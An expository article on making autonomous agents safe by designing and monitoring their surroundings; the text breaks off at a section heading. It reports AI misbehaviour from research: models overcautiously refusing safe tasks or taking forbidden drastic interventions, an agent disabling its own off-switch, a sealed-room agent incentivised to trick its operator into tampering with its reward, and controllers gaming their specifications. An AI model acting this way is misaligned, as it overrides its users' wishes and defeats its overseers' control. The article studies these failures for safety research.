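# Designing and monitoring an autonomous agent's surroundings so that it can be deployed safely

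## Why change the surroundings instead of the agent

An autonomous agent is a robot, vehicle or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a task without a person directing each step. Engineers can make an agent safer by improving it, for instance with better training or sensors. They can also use environment design, which means leaving the agent as it is and changing its surroundings so that its ordinary behaviour does less harm or is easier to predict. Environment design is usually combined with monitoring, which means observing the agent and its surroundings during operation and being able to issue a warning, stop the agent or correct it.

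The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, points out that nobody builds droids to wash dishes at the sink as people do. Engineers instead built the dishwasher, a waterproof box in which a simple machine's few abilities are enough. A robot at the sink would also have to deal with the rest of the kitchen. Scott Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, imagines one scouring a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or mistaking a tablet computer for a plate. The order "wash dishes" is also vague, since it might include fetching plates from other rooms or sweeping up broken glass.

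Robots have improved since 2019, though unevenly. *HarnessPAI* (2026) reports success rates of 75 to 100% on thirteen single actions in simulated kitchens, such as closing a fridge. When the maintainer of the same test suite re-evaluated another system, *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026), the robot moved an object from sink to counter in 29 of 30 attempts but turned on the tap in only 10 and loaded the dishwasher in 7. Whole chores are harder still. In *PAIR*, Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave simulated household robots 120 episodes of everyday tasks, and the robots finished none. Tau Robotics is nonetheless renting out humanoid cleaners at $30 an hour in a San Francisco pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. It is still useful to give a machine surroundings built for its task, like the box of a dishwasher, but how much it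 needs them depends on its abilities, which are changing.

### The agent's model and what it leaves out

The environment is everything the agent can sense or affect, including people, machines, networks, data and permissions. Researchers often describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- a set of states S, the ways the surroundings can be;
- a set of actions A;
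- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a), a number that scores each step.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, and planning is the search for a policy with a high value.

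The agent plans with a model of its surroundings that usually includes only what the task requires. A dishwashing robot's model might contain plates, a sink and a rack, but no tablets. If the reward counts clean objects, the best policy under that model will wash a tablet too. A negative side effect is harm like this, which the agent causes while pursuing its task and that its model of the task left out.

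One repair is to change the agent by adding tablets to its model and a penalty to its reward. Another is to keep tablets off the counter, so that the agent's policy stays the same but the states in which it does damage no longer come up. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) formalizes the second approach as an interaction between an actor that pursues its own task and a designer who modifies the environment in response to the actor's policy. The designer chooses from a finite list of modifications. A number called the slack limits how far the actor's expected reward may fall below the best it could have earned in the original environment.

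### What caution costs, and how preparation pays for it

When unsure, a conservative agent prefers familiar actions, asks for help or stops. This caution limits harm from gaps in the agent's model, but it also makes the agent less useful. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose that a dishwashing robot causes a loss of 50 units when it washes something that is not a dish, and a loss of 0.5 units when it interrupts a resident to ask. The robot should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.5/50, or 1%. On a cluttered counter, where one object in twenty is not a dish and the robot cannot tell which, washing without asking has an expected loss of 2.5 units per object. The robot therefore asks about every object and saves the household little work. If the residents agree to put only dishes in a certain tray, and do so 999 times in 1,000, the expected loss drops to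 0.05 units, and the same robot with the same threshold washes what is in the tray without asking.

Caution reduces harm but makes the robot less useful, and preparing the surroundings restores some of that usefulness. However, the robot now depends on an environment assumption, a statement about the surroundings that must be true for a safety claim to hold. Preparation removes the robot's doubt even when the doubt is justified, so if a guest drops a phone in the tray, the robot will wash it without asking, which it would not have done on the cluttered counter.

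*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which a filter stopped unsafe steps but also refused many safe tasks. The paper's own simulated smart home shows that stopping is not always safe either. In one task, a pan of oil heating on the stove catches fire 170 seconds after the smoke alarm sounds, so a robot that freezes lets the kitchen burn. Sometimes an agent has a safe state, meaning a condition it can retreat to without causing harm, only if the surroundings provide one, for example through a stove that turns itself off.

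A drastic protective step is not necessarily cautious either. ElMallah and colleagues tested six vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The best, Astra, fully succeeded on 12 of 20 tasks in each of two runs. Across all six models, more than twice as many failed episodes involved a forbidden intervention as a missed one. Several models shut off the stove or the water main before looking at a single image, even when the alarm had a harmless cause.

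### Observable, accountable, well specified

Surroundings are observable if the agent or its monitor can detect the facts that matter for safety in time to act on them. In HomeLoop, a smoke alarm alone does not make the kitchen observable, because the same alarm can come from a pan about to ignite, a pan on fire, a resident frying food or a broken sensor, and each calls for a different response. A kitchen camera would show which it is at once. Without one, the robot must use part of the 170 seconds to drive there and look.

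The software counterpart is a program that monitors a home only through its device log. ElMallah and colleagues cite a test in which language models labeled such logs as normal or anomalous, and the best model flagged 78% of the normal ones as anomalous. They take this to suggest that the log did not contain enough information to diagnose the home's state. A stronger model might do better with the same log, but it could not recover facts missing from it. When harmless and dangerous states look alike, a conservative agent has to either halt constantly or guess.

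Surroundings are accountable if each action leaves a record that ties it to an agent and to a responsible person or body. In the smart home that Pyo and colleagues simulate, an oven responds both to its buttons and to network commands, and both change the same device state. The household therefore needs a separate record of commands to tell whether the robot or a child turned the oven on. In software, the usual problem is a shared login. If five programs use one administrator account, the log shows that the administrator deleted a file but doesn't show which program did it.

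Robbins recounts that in 2018 an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon explained that the device had misheard a series of commands. Robbins complains that this explanation did little to help other owners prevent a repeat. An explanation that only the manufacturer has may settle who was at fault, but it does not let the people who live with the device fix their own setup.

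The remaining property is that the surroundings are well specified, meaning that their limits, rules and contents are stated correctly and hold in fact. A mistake here is easy to overlook because everything seems to work until something fails. A robot lawnmower, for example, depends on a border wire around the lawn. If the wire is on the wrong side of a flowerbed, the mower will cut the flowers even though it has no fault. ElMallah and colleagues describe a smart-home safety rule that the water valve must close when the leak sensor is wet. The rule is right only if a wet sensor means a leak. In two of the HomeLoop tasks, the cause of the wet reading is a spill or a faulty sensor, so closing the valve is an error, and a monitor that enforces the rule will reliably produce it.

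### From the reach of an arm to the enveloped world

Prepared surroundings of this kind are called an "envelope", a term from industrial robotics. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) gives the engineers' definition of a robot's envelope as the three-dimensional space the robot can reach. For an arm bolted to a factory floor, this is a matter of geometry and determines where to put the fence. In *The Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2014) defines the envelope more broadly, as the space within which a robot can work *successfully*. Besides reach, success may depend on lighting, where the parts lie, or whether a machine can read the label. A driverless vehicle's operational design domain, the stated conditions of area, weather and road type in which it is meant to operate, is an envelope in this broader sense.

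Floridi argues that enveloping was once confined to individual appliances, such as dishwashers, or to industrial buildings, but that sensors, tags, satellites and machine-readable documents now spread it through homes, offices and streets. On his account, driverless vehicles get around more easily because their surroundings suit them better, not because machines have become intelligent.

In the 2019 article, Floridi separates a problem's complexity, measured by the computing steps and memory it takes, from its difficulty, measured by the physical skill it takes. Tying shoelaces is simple but difficult, while chess is very complex but easy in his sense, since moving a piece takes no dexterity. Machines handle complexity well and difficulty badly, so the way forward is to turn difficult tasks into complex ones. The more capable the machine, the less enveloping it needs. Floridi therefore expects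 a driverless shuttle at an airport sooner than a driverless school bus in his village, which has snow and no phone signal, and he doubts that humanoids will do the ironing at home.

These are examples rather than measurements, and because machines and surroundings have changed together, we can't tell from history alone which change was responsible for the progress. Pyo and colleagues tested this more directly by changing what the surroundings offered while keeping the same robot policies. When a planning program could operate appliances over the network as well as through their buttons, success at operating devices rose from under 2% to about 14%, but the robots completed no task. Even when they were given a correct plan, over 90% of the failed attempts stalled at moving about, grasping something or opening a door. The same team surveyed what people would ask such a robot to do and found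 that network commands alone could finish 39.6% of the 1,443 requests. Preparing the appliances therefore helps the robot operate them, but to get further by changing the surroundings, the household would have to adapt its doors and floors as well.

A home is harder to arrange around a robot than a factory is. A production line can deliver parts to predictable positions, as Wai-keung Fung writes in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), but clothes, toys, children and pets keep moving around a family home.

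Enveloped surroundings also have their own dangers. Floridi, in *Enveloping the World*, notes that some pressing problems in cyber-security and financial markets arise where all the relevant data are machine-readable and programs can act in fractions of a second. An agent can work there because of these features, but they also allow it to do damage quickly.

### What one must know to draw an envelope

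Floridi describes the conditions under which machines succeed. Robbins uses the same idea to ask when a machine is acceptable. He is concerned with machine learning, whose results even its developers often cannot explain. He argues that we can do without the explanation if we know the system's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries.

A program that checks moles for cancer takes a photograph of a mole as its input. Its function is to classify the mole, and its output is "malignant" or "not malignant". The training data for such programs came mostly from fair-skinned patients, so the programs do poorly on darker skin. A system's boundaries are the situations it is expected to encounter. A robot vacuum cleaner works on one floor of a home, which its owner can inspect for trouble beforehand. A robot that guides a blind person through town has no such limit, so nobody can list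 everything it will encounter.

According to Robbins, a machine may have unknowable inputs only if its outputs are such that this does not matter. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, could receive video from every street camera in the world and would still only produce a legal move. A driverless car has unlimited inputs too, but its outputs can kill. Robbins concludes that if the car's envelope is too hard to build, putting the car on the road is unethical.

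An obvious objection is that a car without an envelope may still kill fewer people than human drivers do. Robbins mentions Elon Musk's charge that critics of self-driving cars are "killing people", and answers that envelopment leaves AI plenty of room, since spam filters, X-ray readers and game programs are already enveloped. That does not fully address whether the cars would save lives. Elsewhere Robbins does compare using a machine with not using it. He accepts software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, partly because callers are no worse off than before if it misses a case. He grants that a robot that sorts hospital patients by urgency might do less harm than people, but thinks this is next to impossible to establish, especially before anyone has used it. The disagreement is therefore about whether one may learn a machine's risks by deploying it. Someone who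 accepts a good injury record as evidence, rather than demanding the knowledge beforehand, will reject Robbins's verdict on cars.

Robbins's argument is also dated because he sets aside general-purpose AI, which his requirements would exclude, as "not even on the horizon". The models in HomeLoop take in camera images, text and device readings, and choose among many kinds of action in a home that keeps changing, so nobody can write out all their possible inputs. For such systems, the useful part of the list is what people can set from outside: which valves the home's control hub lets the agent close, which rooms it can enter, or, for a program, which files and networks its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) lets it reach.

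### Who adapts to whom

All this invites the objection that people will end up arranging their lives for the convenience of machines. Floridi raises it himself, in *The Fourth Revolution*, with a parody of a marriage. One spouse does more and more of the housework but is stubborn and will not change. The other is flexible, and increasingly lazy and dependent. The marriage works because everything in it bends around the stubborn one, and that one is the technology. People might come to build houses with round walls and high-legged furniture to suit a robot vacuum cleaner. (Floridi admits to wishing that his own house were friendlier to it.)

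He does not think the danger is new. Most people live in rectangular rooms because bricks, concrete and the circular saw make straight lines easier to build, and the residents had little say in it. He thinks people should shape the process deliberately by rejecting the worst distortions, knowingly tolerating minor or temporary ones, and meanwhile designing technology that requires less adaptation from its users.

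This aim is hard to fault, but it leaves open who decides. The people who gain from the agent are often not the ones who have to adapt. Robbins uses roads as an example. A full envelope for driverless cars would keep pedestrians and cyclists off the roads. Drivers who could not afford a new car would be left with decaying roads while the money went elsewhere. If the cars came to rely on sensors implanted in people, they would not detect anyone who refused the implant. He therefore wants the required envelope stated before the machine arrives, so that people can still decide the machine is not worth having. The finite list of modifications in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* could serve a similar purpose on a small scale, if the people who live in the place write it.

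### Kinds of evidence

Whether preparing an agent's surroundings makes the agent safe to deploy is partly an empirical question, and there are several kinds of evidence. A proof holds wherever its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show whether a particular kitchen or server meets them.

Simulation lets researchers stage fires and floods without hurting anyone and repeat them with one thing changed, but the results depend on the designers' choices. ElMallah and colleagues deliberately made their smoke sensor sensitive enough for frying food to trigger it, so their benchmark can measure how a model handles a false alarm but not how often false alarms happen in real homes. In an earlier simulator, the world paused while the agent computed its next move. When other researchers let the hazards keep spreading during that time, GPT-4, previously the strongest agent, did worse on average than a fixed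 set of rules.

Controlled tests with real machines or real software remove some of these doubts. The experimenter can hold the agent constant, change one feature of the surroundings and attribute any difference in the results to that feature. But the experimenter also chooses the hazards, so the test leaves out any that nobody thought of.

Records from deployed agents show how much harm occurred in real use and over how many hours. But companies choose where to deploy and tend to improve the agent and its surroundings at the same time, so a low injury rate seldom shows which of the two caused it. Accident and incident reports are the best source on how an assumption about the environment fails, and they often describe the failure step by step. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody files a report when the assumption is false but nothing happens.

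## What theory says a cautious agent needs from its surroundings

The dishwashing robot in the earlier calculation asks for help whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1%, so it has to know that chance. In an unfamiliar home, it can only estimate the chance from experience, and its designers never thought of some of the possible mistakes. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines a conservative agent for this situation and proves theorems about how it behaves.

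### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the surroundings respond to the agent's actions and what reward follows. The agent assigns each model a probability, called its weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every observation. Unlike in a Markov decision process, what happens next may depend on the whole history, so the surroundings can keep changing and never return to the same state.

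To choose a plan, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the top ones until their total weight exceeds a number β between 0 and 1.
2. For each plan, it works out the expected reward under every model it kept, and takes the lowest.
3. It picks the plan whose lowest value is highest.

The agent follows the policy π that maximizes min V(π, ν), where V(π, ν) is the value of π under model ν and the minimum is over the models the agent kept. With a higher β, the agent keeps more models and is more pessimistic.

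An agent like this avoids anything new, so it needs another way to learn. Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, a person or a known-safe policy that can choose an action in its place. At each step the agent samples one world-model and one hypothesis about how the mentor acts, according to their weights, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

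Two of the theorems show that, in the long run, the agent's policy performs at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened, such as a kitchen fire. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E, although the mentor might. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even be able to recognize it.

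The proof uses an imaginary twin of the true world, identical except that all rewards drop to zero forever once E happens. Until E happens, the twin and the true model make the same predictions, so no observation can lower the twin's weight relative to the truth. If the twin is among the models the agent keeps, every plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another plan or, if all its plans are worth zero, defers to the mentor. This protection lasts for the agent's whole life with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the twin's initial weight.

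This bound is useful only when β is very close to 1. If the twin starts with a weight of one in a million and the designers want 99% confidence, 1 − β can be at most one in a hundred million. At β = 0.95, the bound guarantees nothing for any event whose twin starts with a weight of 5% or less. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, so that the weight of the true model grows. The twin's weight grows in fixed proportion to it, so a twin that began far less probable than the true model stays that way.

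The theorems also assume that the true environment is among the world-models and that the mentor's real policy is among the hypotheses about the mentor. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and those the agent actually receives must stay above some positive minimum. The collection of models must also contain the twin. A collection large enough to make these assumptions safe is far too large to compute with, so practical systems could at best approximate the agent. The performance results hold only in the limit. No general bound on the losses along the way is possible, because an unknown environment may contain traps, which are actions whose damage no later action can repair.

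### What a barrier changes

An invented example shows how the surroundings affect the agent's choice. A robot must carry dishes to another room. Plan A is a short route past the top of a staircase, and plan B is a longer route that avoids the stairs. The robot has three models of the floor near the stairs. If the floor is slick, the robot will slide and fall unless the household puts up a barrier.

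| Model of the floor | Weight | Plan A, no barrier | Plan A, with barrier | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Damp | 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Slick | 0.1 | −100 | 8 | 5 |

(The theory requires rewards between 0 and 1, but shifting and shrinking these numbers to fit would not change any of the choices.)

Let β be 0.95. The dry and damp models have a combined weight of only 0.9, so the robot keeps the slick model too. Without a barrier, the worst case is −100 for plan A and 5 for plan B, so the robot takes the long route. With the barrier, a robot that slides only bumps into it, so the worst case for plan A rises to 8 and the robot takes the short route.

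At β = 0.85, the dry and damp models are enough, so the robot drops the slick model. It then takes the short route even without a barrier, with a 10% chance of falling down the stairs. The barrier therefore makes the more pessimistic robot more useful and keeps the less pessimistic one from harm.

The barrier can change the pessimistic robot's choice only if the robot's models include it. If the robot's sensors cannot detect the barrier, the robot keeps taking the long route and the household gains nothing.

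Doubt about the barrier is harder to handle, because the robot's choice can depend on how the designers divide up the models. Suppose the barrier would give way 40% of the time. The designers might split the slick model into one with a firm barrier, at weight 0.06, and one with a weak barrier, at weight 0.04. The dry, damp and firm-barrier models add up to 0.96, so the robot drops the weak-barrier model and takes the short route, with a 4% chance of a fall. If the designers instead keep a single slick model in which the barrier fails 40% of the time, plan A is worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 100 = −35.2 under that model, and the robot takes the long route.

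### A penalty for changing what is possible

Attainable utility preservation is a different way to make an agent cautious without listing everything it must not do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the observation that damage usually gets in the way of many goals at once. A broken vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalize it for changing how well it could pursue them. The agent's score for action a in state s is

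R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could get on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds, each with one tempting side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner for good, bumping into a person or disabling an off-switch. The full method had the best outcome in all five, and an ordinary learner in only two. Changing what the agent compares its actions with led to strange behavior. A version that measured changes from the starting state blocked a pallet that was already moving when the agent arrived. Another version compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted. It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Choosing a comparison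 therefore means assuming which changes in the surroundings are normal.

The method also works in larger environments, but less consistently. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested it in a game with billions of states, in which patterns of living cells evolve and the agent can disturb them. On the task where new cells appear at random, their agent caused 39% of an ordinary learner's side effects and earned 111% of its reward. On another task, it caused 63% of the ordinary learner's side effects but earned less reward. When they made the penalty strong enough, the agent stopped moving. The penalty also affects only the behavior the agent has learned by the end of training, so the agent can still make serious mistakes while it trains.

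### A sealed room

The safety of the boxed myopic agent depends much more on its surroundings. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

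The agent is myopic, meaning it chooses actions only to earn reward in the current episode. A very capable agent that seeks reward would normally have a reason to gain power in the outside world, because it could then control its own rewards. In the sealed room it has no such reason, because the episode's rewards are already fixed by the time its actions can affect anything outside.

However, the agent has to learn that this is so, and Cohen and colleagues describe how it might instead come to treat its reward as whatever number is in a certain memory cell of the computer. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into having someone outside tamper with that cell after the episode. To prevent this, they lower the initial weight of any world-model that needs a lot of memory during an episode. They reason that a model that tracks the outside world while the door is shut needs more memory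 than one that leaves it frozen until the door opens.

They prove that as this penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually settle on models in which influencing the outside world earns it nothing. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the models, that the dangerous models need more memory, and that nobody tampers with the computer. They offer some evidence for the memory assumption from a public leaderboard of game-playing programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments, but this is weak support for a claim about models of the whole world. The theorem also does not cover the episodes before the agent has settled.

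Even when all the assumptions hold, the room removes only the agent's incentive to influence the outside world. The operator still leaves with whatever the agent wrote. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to be convincing, whether or not it is correct, and they regard this as a safe failure that people can fix by trial and error. That is plausible for a flawed proof, but less so for a flawed drug design that someone acts on before finding the flaw. The room also rules out any job that requires acting outside during the episode, such as carrying dishes.

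### Safe if the assumption holds

Each of these designs is safe only under certain conditions, some of which concern the surroundings. Engineers who verify hardware and software have studied such conditional claims as assume-guarantee reasoning. They state an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G, then prove "if A, then G". That statement is true whenever A is false, whether or not G holds, so the proof gives no information about safety once the assumption fails.

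This matters most when a computer builds the controller automatically from the specification, which engineers call synthesis. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system that must meet its deadlines as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If a 101st plane arrives, the assumption is false, and a controller that then serves no planes at all still satisfies its specification. People would want the controller to ignore the extra plane or respond a little more slowly, but the specification doesn't require either. A synthesis program might therefore produce the controller that stops serving planes, because it needs a smaller circuit.

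Bloem and colleagues argue that correctness in this sense is only one of four goals. A good system should also do as well as it can when the assumption fails, keep trying even if it cannot be sure of success, and help the environment satisfy the assumption where possible. They review methods for each goal and find that each falls short in some way. In one method, the controller keeps its full guarantee through up to k violations, as long as a period without violations follows that is long enough for it to recover. This suits surroundings where people occasionally leave a gate open, but not ones where someone has removed the gate.

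### The weakest assumption that is enough

Somebody has to keep every assumption about the environment true, so designers want to assume as little as possible. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) takes a specification that no controller can meet and studies how to compute the least that must be assumed about the environment to make it achievable.

In one example, a controller must eventually grant every request but must not give a grant immediately after a cancel signal. If the environment sends the cancel signal forever, the controller can never grant anything. Assuming that nobody ever cancels solves the problem, but then the controller can ignore the cancel signal. It is enough to assume that after each request, the cancel signal eventually stops unless a grant has already come, which still allows people to cancel.

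Often there is no single weakest assumption. For example, a robot might have to choose one of two doors and wait there until it opens. Assuming that the left door will eventually open is enough, and so is assuming that the right door will. Assuming only that one of the two will open is not enough, because the robot has to choose without knowing which. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a specification with two input signals also has no single weakest assumption. In such cases people can use mathematics to list the options, but they have to decide for themselves which assumption they are willing to keep true.

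When assumptions only forbid certain moves by the environment and do not also restrict the controller, there is a unique smallest set of forbidden moves, and an algorithm can find it efficiently. It is harder to find the smallest set of assumptions that certain things will keep happening, such as a door opening again and again. That problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

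The environment must also be able to satisfy the assumption. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) therefore defines an environment assumption as a non-empty set of strategies that the environment could follow. Without this condition, one could assume something impossible and "prove" any system safe. For assumptions written in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing what happens over time, checking the condition can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Short assumptions are therefore easier to check, and they are also easier for people to maintain.

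### How far the surroundings may stray

A designer with a finished system may want to know how wrong the assumptions about its environment can be before the system becomes unsafe. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by defining a system's safe envelope exactly. It models the environment as a set of states with transitions between them. A deviation is a set of extra transitions, which represent things the environment might do that the original model left out. The safe envelope consists of the largest deviations under which the system's safety property still holds.

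The main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, some fatal. In this example, the machine is the agent and the nurse at the keyboard is its environment. In the expected routine, the nurse types "x" for X-ray or "e" for electron mode, presses enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and presses "b" to fire. The safety property is that the machine never fires an X-ray unless a part called the flattener is in place. Both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, satisfy this property if the nurse follows the routine, so ordinary verification shows no difference between them.

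The envelopes do differ. Suppose the nurse types "e" by mistake, presses the up arrow, and changes it to "x". The flattener then needs time to rotate into place. The Therac-20 had a hardware interlock that blocked the beam until the flattener arrived. The Therac-25 did not, so a nurse who continued too quickly could fire an unflattened X-ray at the patient. The proof of safety was correct, but it assumed that the nurse would never correct a typing mistake.

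Meira-Góes and colleagues then changed the model of the Therac-25 so that, after the "beam ready" message appears, its terminal ignores all keys until the flattener is in place. Their tool found that the repaired design tolerates the same deviations as the Therac-20. Engineers can use envelopes in this way to compare two designs that both pass the usual test and to see which behavior of the surroundings one tolerates and the other does not.

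The method can take a lot of computation. An environment with only 5 states and 4 actions has 100 possible transitions, and so about 10³⁰ possible sets of them. The tool avoids trying them all, but its running time still grows exponentially in the worst case. Meira-Góes and colleagues leave to future work systems that are probabilistic and systems that observe only part of their surroundings, and most robots are both. This kind of envelope also doesn't show how often the surroundings will leave it.

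### Violations that nobody notices

How often the environment assumption fails can matter more than how good the proof is. To use invented numbers, suppose an agent causes harm once in 1,000,000 hours while its surroundings stay inside the envelope. The assumption fails in 1 of every 1,000 hours, a monitor misses 10% of these violations, and 20% of the missed ones lead to harm.

A million hours then include 1,000 violations. The monitor catches 900 and misses 100, and 20 of the missed ones end in harm. Inside the envelope, where the proof applies, harm happens about once, so missed violations cause harm about 20 times as often.

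Making the agent ten times safer inside the envelope would lower the total from 21 harms to about 20.1. Halving the share of violations that the monitor misses would lower it to 11. The two sources of harm would be equal if the monitor missed only 0.5% of violations, or if violations were twenty times rarer. The ratio would differ with other numbers, but a very low risk inside the envelope does little to reduce total harm unless violations are also very rare or the monitor catches nearly all of them.

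The share of violations that the monitor misses is also the hardest of these numbers to measure, because operators do not hear about the ones it misses. They would have to stage violations and count how many it catches.

### When doing nothing is not safe

The calculation treats the 900 violations that the monitor catches as harmless, which is true only if the agent has a safe state to retreat to. If stopping causes harm in 5% of those cases, it adds 45 harms, more than twice as many as the missed violations cause. In that case the household should pay for a stove that turns itself off before it pays for a better monitor. Accident reports include cases in which stopping was the dangerous thing to do.

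Attainable utility preservation is the most exposed to this problem, because it measures every action against doing nothing. In the simulated smart home, the pan of oil catches fire if the robot freezes. If the robot does nothing at the last moment when it can still turn off the stove, it loses the kitchen and most of what it could have done there. Turning off the stove therefore makes a large difference to the auxiliary goals, so the method penalizes the robot heavily for it.

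Designers could penalize only losses of ability, so that the agent isn't penalized for a rescue. Turner and colleagues tried a version like that, and the agent disabled its own off-switch, because it can do more when nobody shuts it down and this version did not penalize the gain. Penalizing gains as well makes the agent accept being switched off, but also makes it reluctant to put out a fire. Designers could add a reward for preventing fires, but only if they thought of fires beforehand, and the method was meant to spare them from listing such things.

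The pessimistic agent treats doing nothing like any other option. If every plan might end in disaster, it picks the one with the least bad worst case, or defers to the mentor if every worst case has a value of zero. It therefore needs a mentor who can act in time.

### When the mentor is absent or wrong

In the theory, the mentor answers within a single step and the environment does not change in the meantime. A real person may take minutes to answer, or be asleep. Cohen and Hutter prove nothing about an agent whose question goes unanswered, so its designers have to choose what it does while it waits, which again requires a safe state. A mentor reached by phone is part of the agent's surroundings, so "someone will answer within 30 seconds" is an environment assumption that the monitor should check.

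The safety theorem allows the mentor to cause the event E, so it protects people only from harms that the mentor would not cause. A mentor's mistake can also remove the protection for the future. Suppose that the mentor once washes a tablet computer in the sink, and rewards keep coming in afterwards. The imaginary twin predicted that washing a tablet would end all reward, so its weight drops to zero. The theorem then gives no further protection against washing tablets, although other models may still lead the agent to avoid it. Careful preparation of the surroundings therefore matters most while the mentor is showing the agent what to do. Keeping tablets away from the sink during that period, for example, would prevent this mistake.

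Cohen and Hutter also distinguish a mentor who acts from a supervisor who watches and steps in. People may reliably avoid causing a disaster because they would never do anything complicated enough to cause it, yet fail to recognize when an agent is heading for the same disaster. Many practical monitoring schemes therefore require more of a person than Cohen and Hutter's agent does, since a supervisor has to recognize danger, while the agent's mentor has to act well.

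### When the agent can move the barrier

A proof of the form "if A, then G" leaves a loophole if the agent can make A false. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a football coach who promises to win as long as none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player near the end of the match. In their software example, a controller must grant every request promptly, on the assumption that users keep sending requests but never repeat one before it has been granted. If the controller never grants anything, users who are waiting for a grant can never send another request. This makes the assumption false, so the controller meets its specification without granting any requests.

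Chatterjee and colleagues allow only assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the controller does. This closes the loophole, but it is a strong condition. A robot strong enough to carry dishes may also be able to push over the barrier at the stairs, in which case the designers could not assume that the barrier is standing. The household would have to bolt the barrier down, or the designers would have to prove separately that the robot never pushes it.

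The pessimistic agent offers some protection here. Cohen and Hutter show that if β is high enough, an event that has never happened is probably of no use to the agent, because its worst-case value is zero. If nobody has ever moved the barrier, the agent has no reason to be the first. But if the mentor moves it every week to clean the stairs, the theorem no longer applies. The penalty in attainable utility preservation measures only what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent that can build or start a second machine might keep its own abilities steady while the other machine changes the surroundings without a penalty.

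These gaps are a reason to put whatever a proof relies on out of the agent's reach. They also matter for the repaired Therac-25, whose software lock is, in the model, as good as the Therac-20's hardware interlock. In a real machine, the lock would be part of the same software that had contained the fault, and a later update could remove it without anyone noticing. A separate hardware interlock would still block the beam.

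## Simulation studies of redesigning the environment

Designers who know what an agent needs from its surroundings still have to choose what to change. A household could keep a robot from falling down the stairs by adding a barrier, a door or a non-slip floor, but each costs money and may interfere with something else. Computer scientists treat this choice as an optimization problem and have tested their methods mostly on simulated grids and standard planning puzzles.

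### The designer moves first

Zhang, Chen and Parkes stated the problem in general form in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (2009). An agent's decisions depend in a fixed way on its environment and on parameters θ that describe its preferences and abilities. A designer cannot alter the agent but can make a change Δ to the environment, chosen from a limited set. The agent then does whatever is best for it in the changed environment, and the designer wants that response to score well on the designer's own measure, G.

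Sometimes several responses are equally good for the agent, and the designer can't tell which it will pick. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the designer assume the worst and choose the change that maximizes

min G(x, Δ)

where x ranges over all the responses that are best for the agent after the change. If a barrier makes a dangerous route exactly as long as a safe one, it counts as no protection, because the robot might still take the dangerous route.

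If the designer also does not know θ, they make a change, watch the agent's response, and rule out every value of θ that would have led to a different response. With 20 candidate values, a measure G that runs from 0 to 100 and a tolerance of 1, this takes at most 27 rounds. In some rounds the designer guesses wrong and the agent does something the designer did not want, so it is better to run the rounds in simulation when the unwanted behavior could hurt someone.

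The method assumes the agent does not consider how its behavior will influence later changes to its environment. An agent that looked ahead might misbehave to get surroundings it prefers. Zhang and colleagues describe a special case in which a patient agent still ends up doing what the designer wants, but this requires the agent to prefer any changed environment to the present one.

### Making the goal clear early

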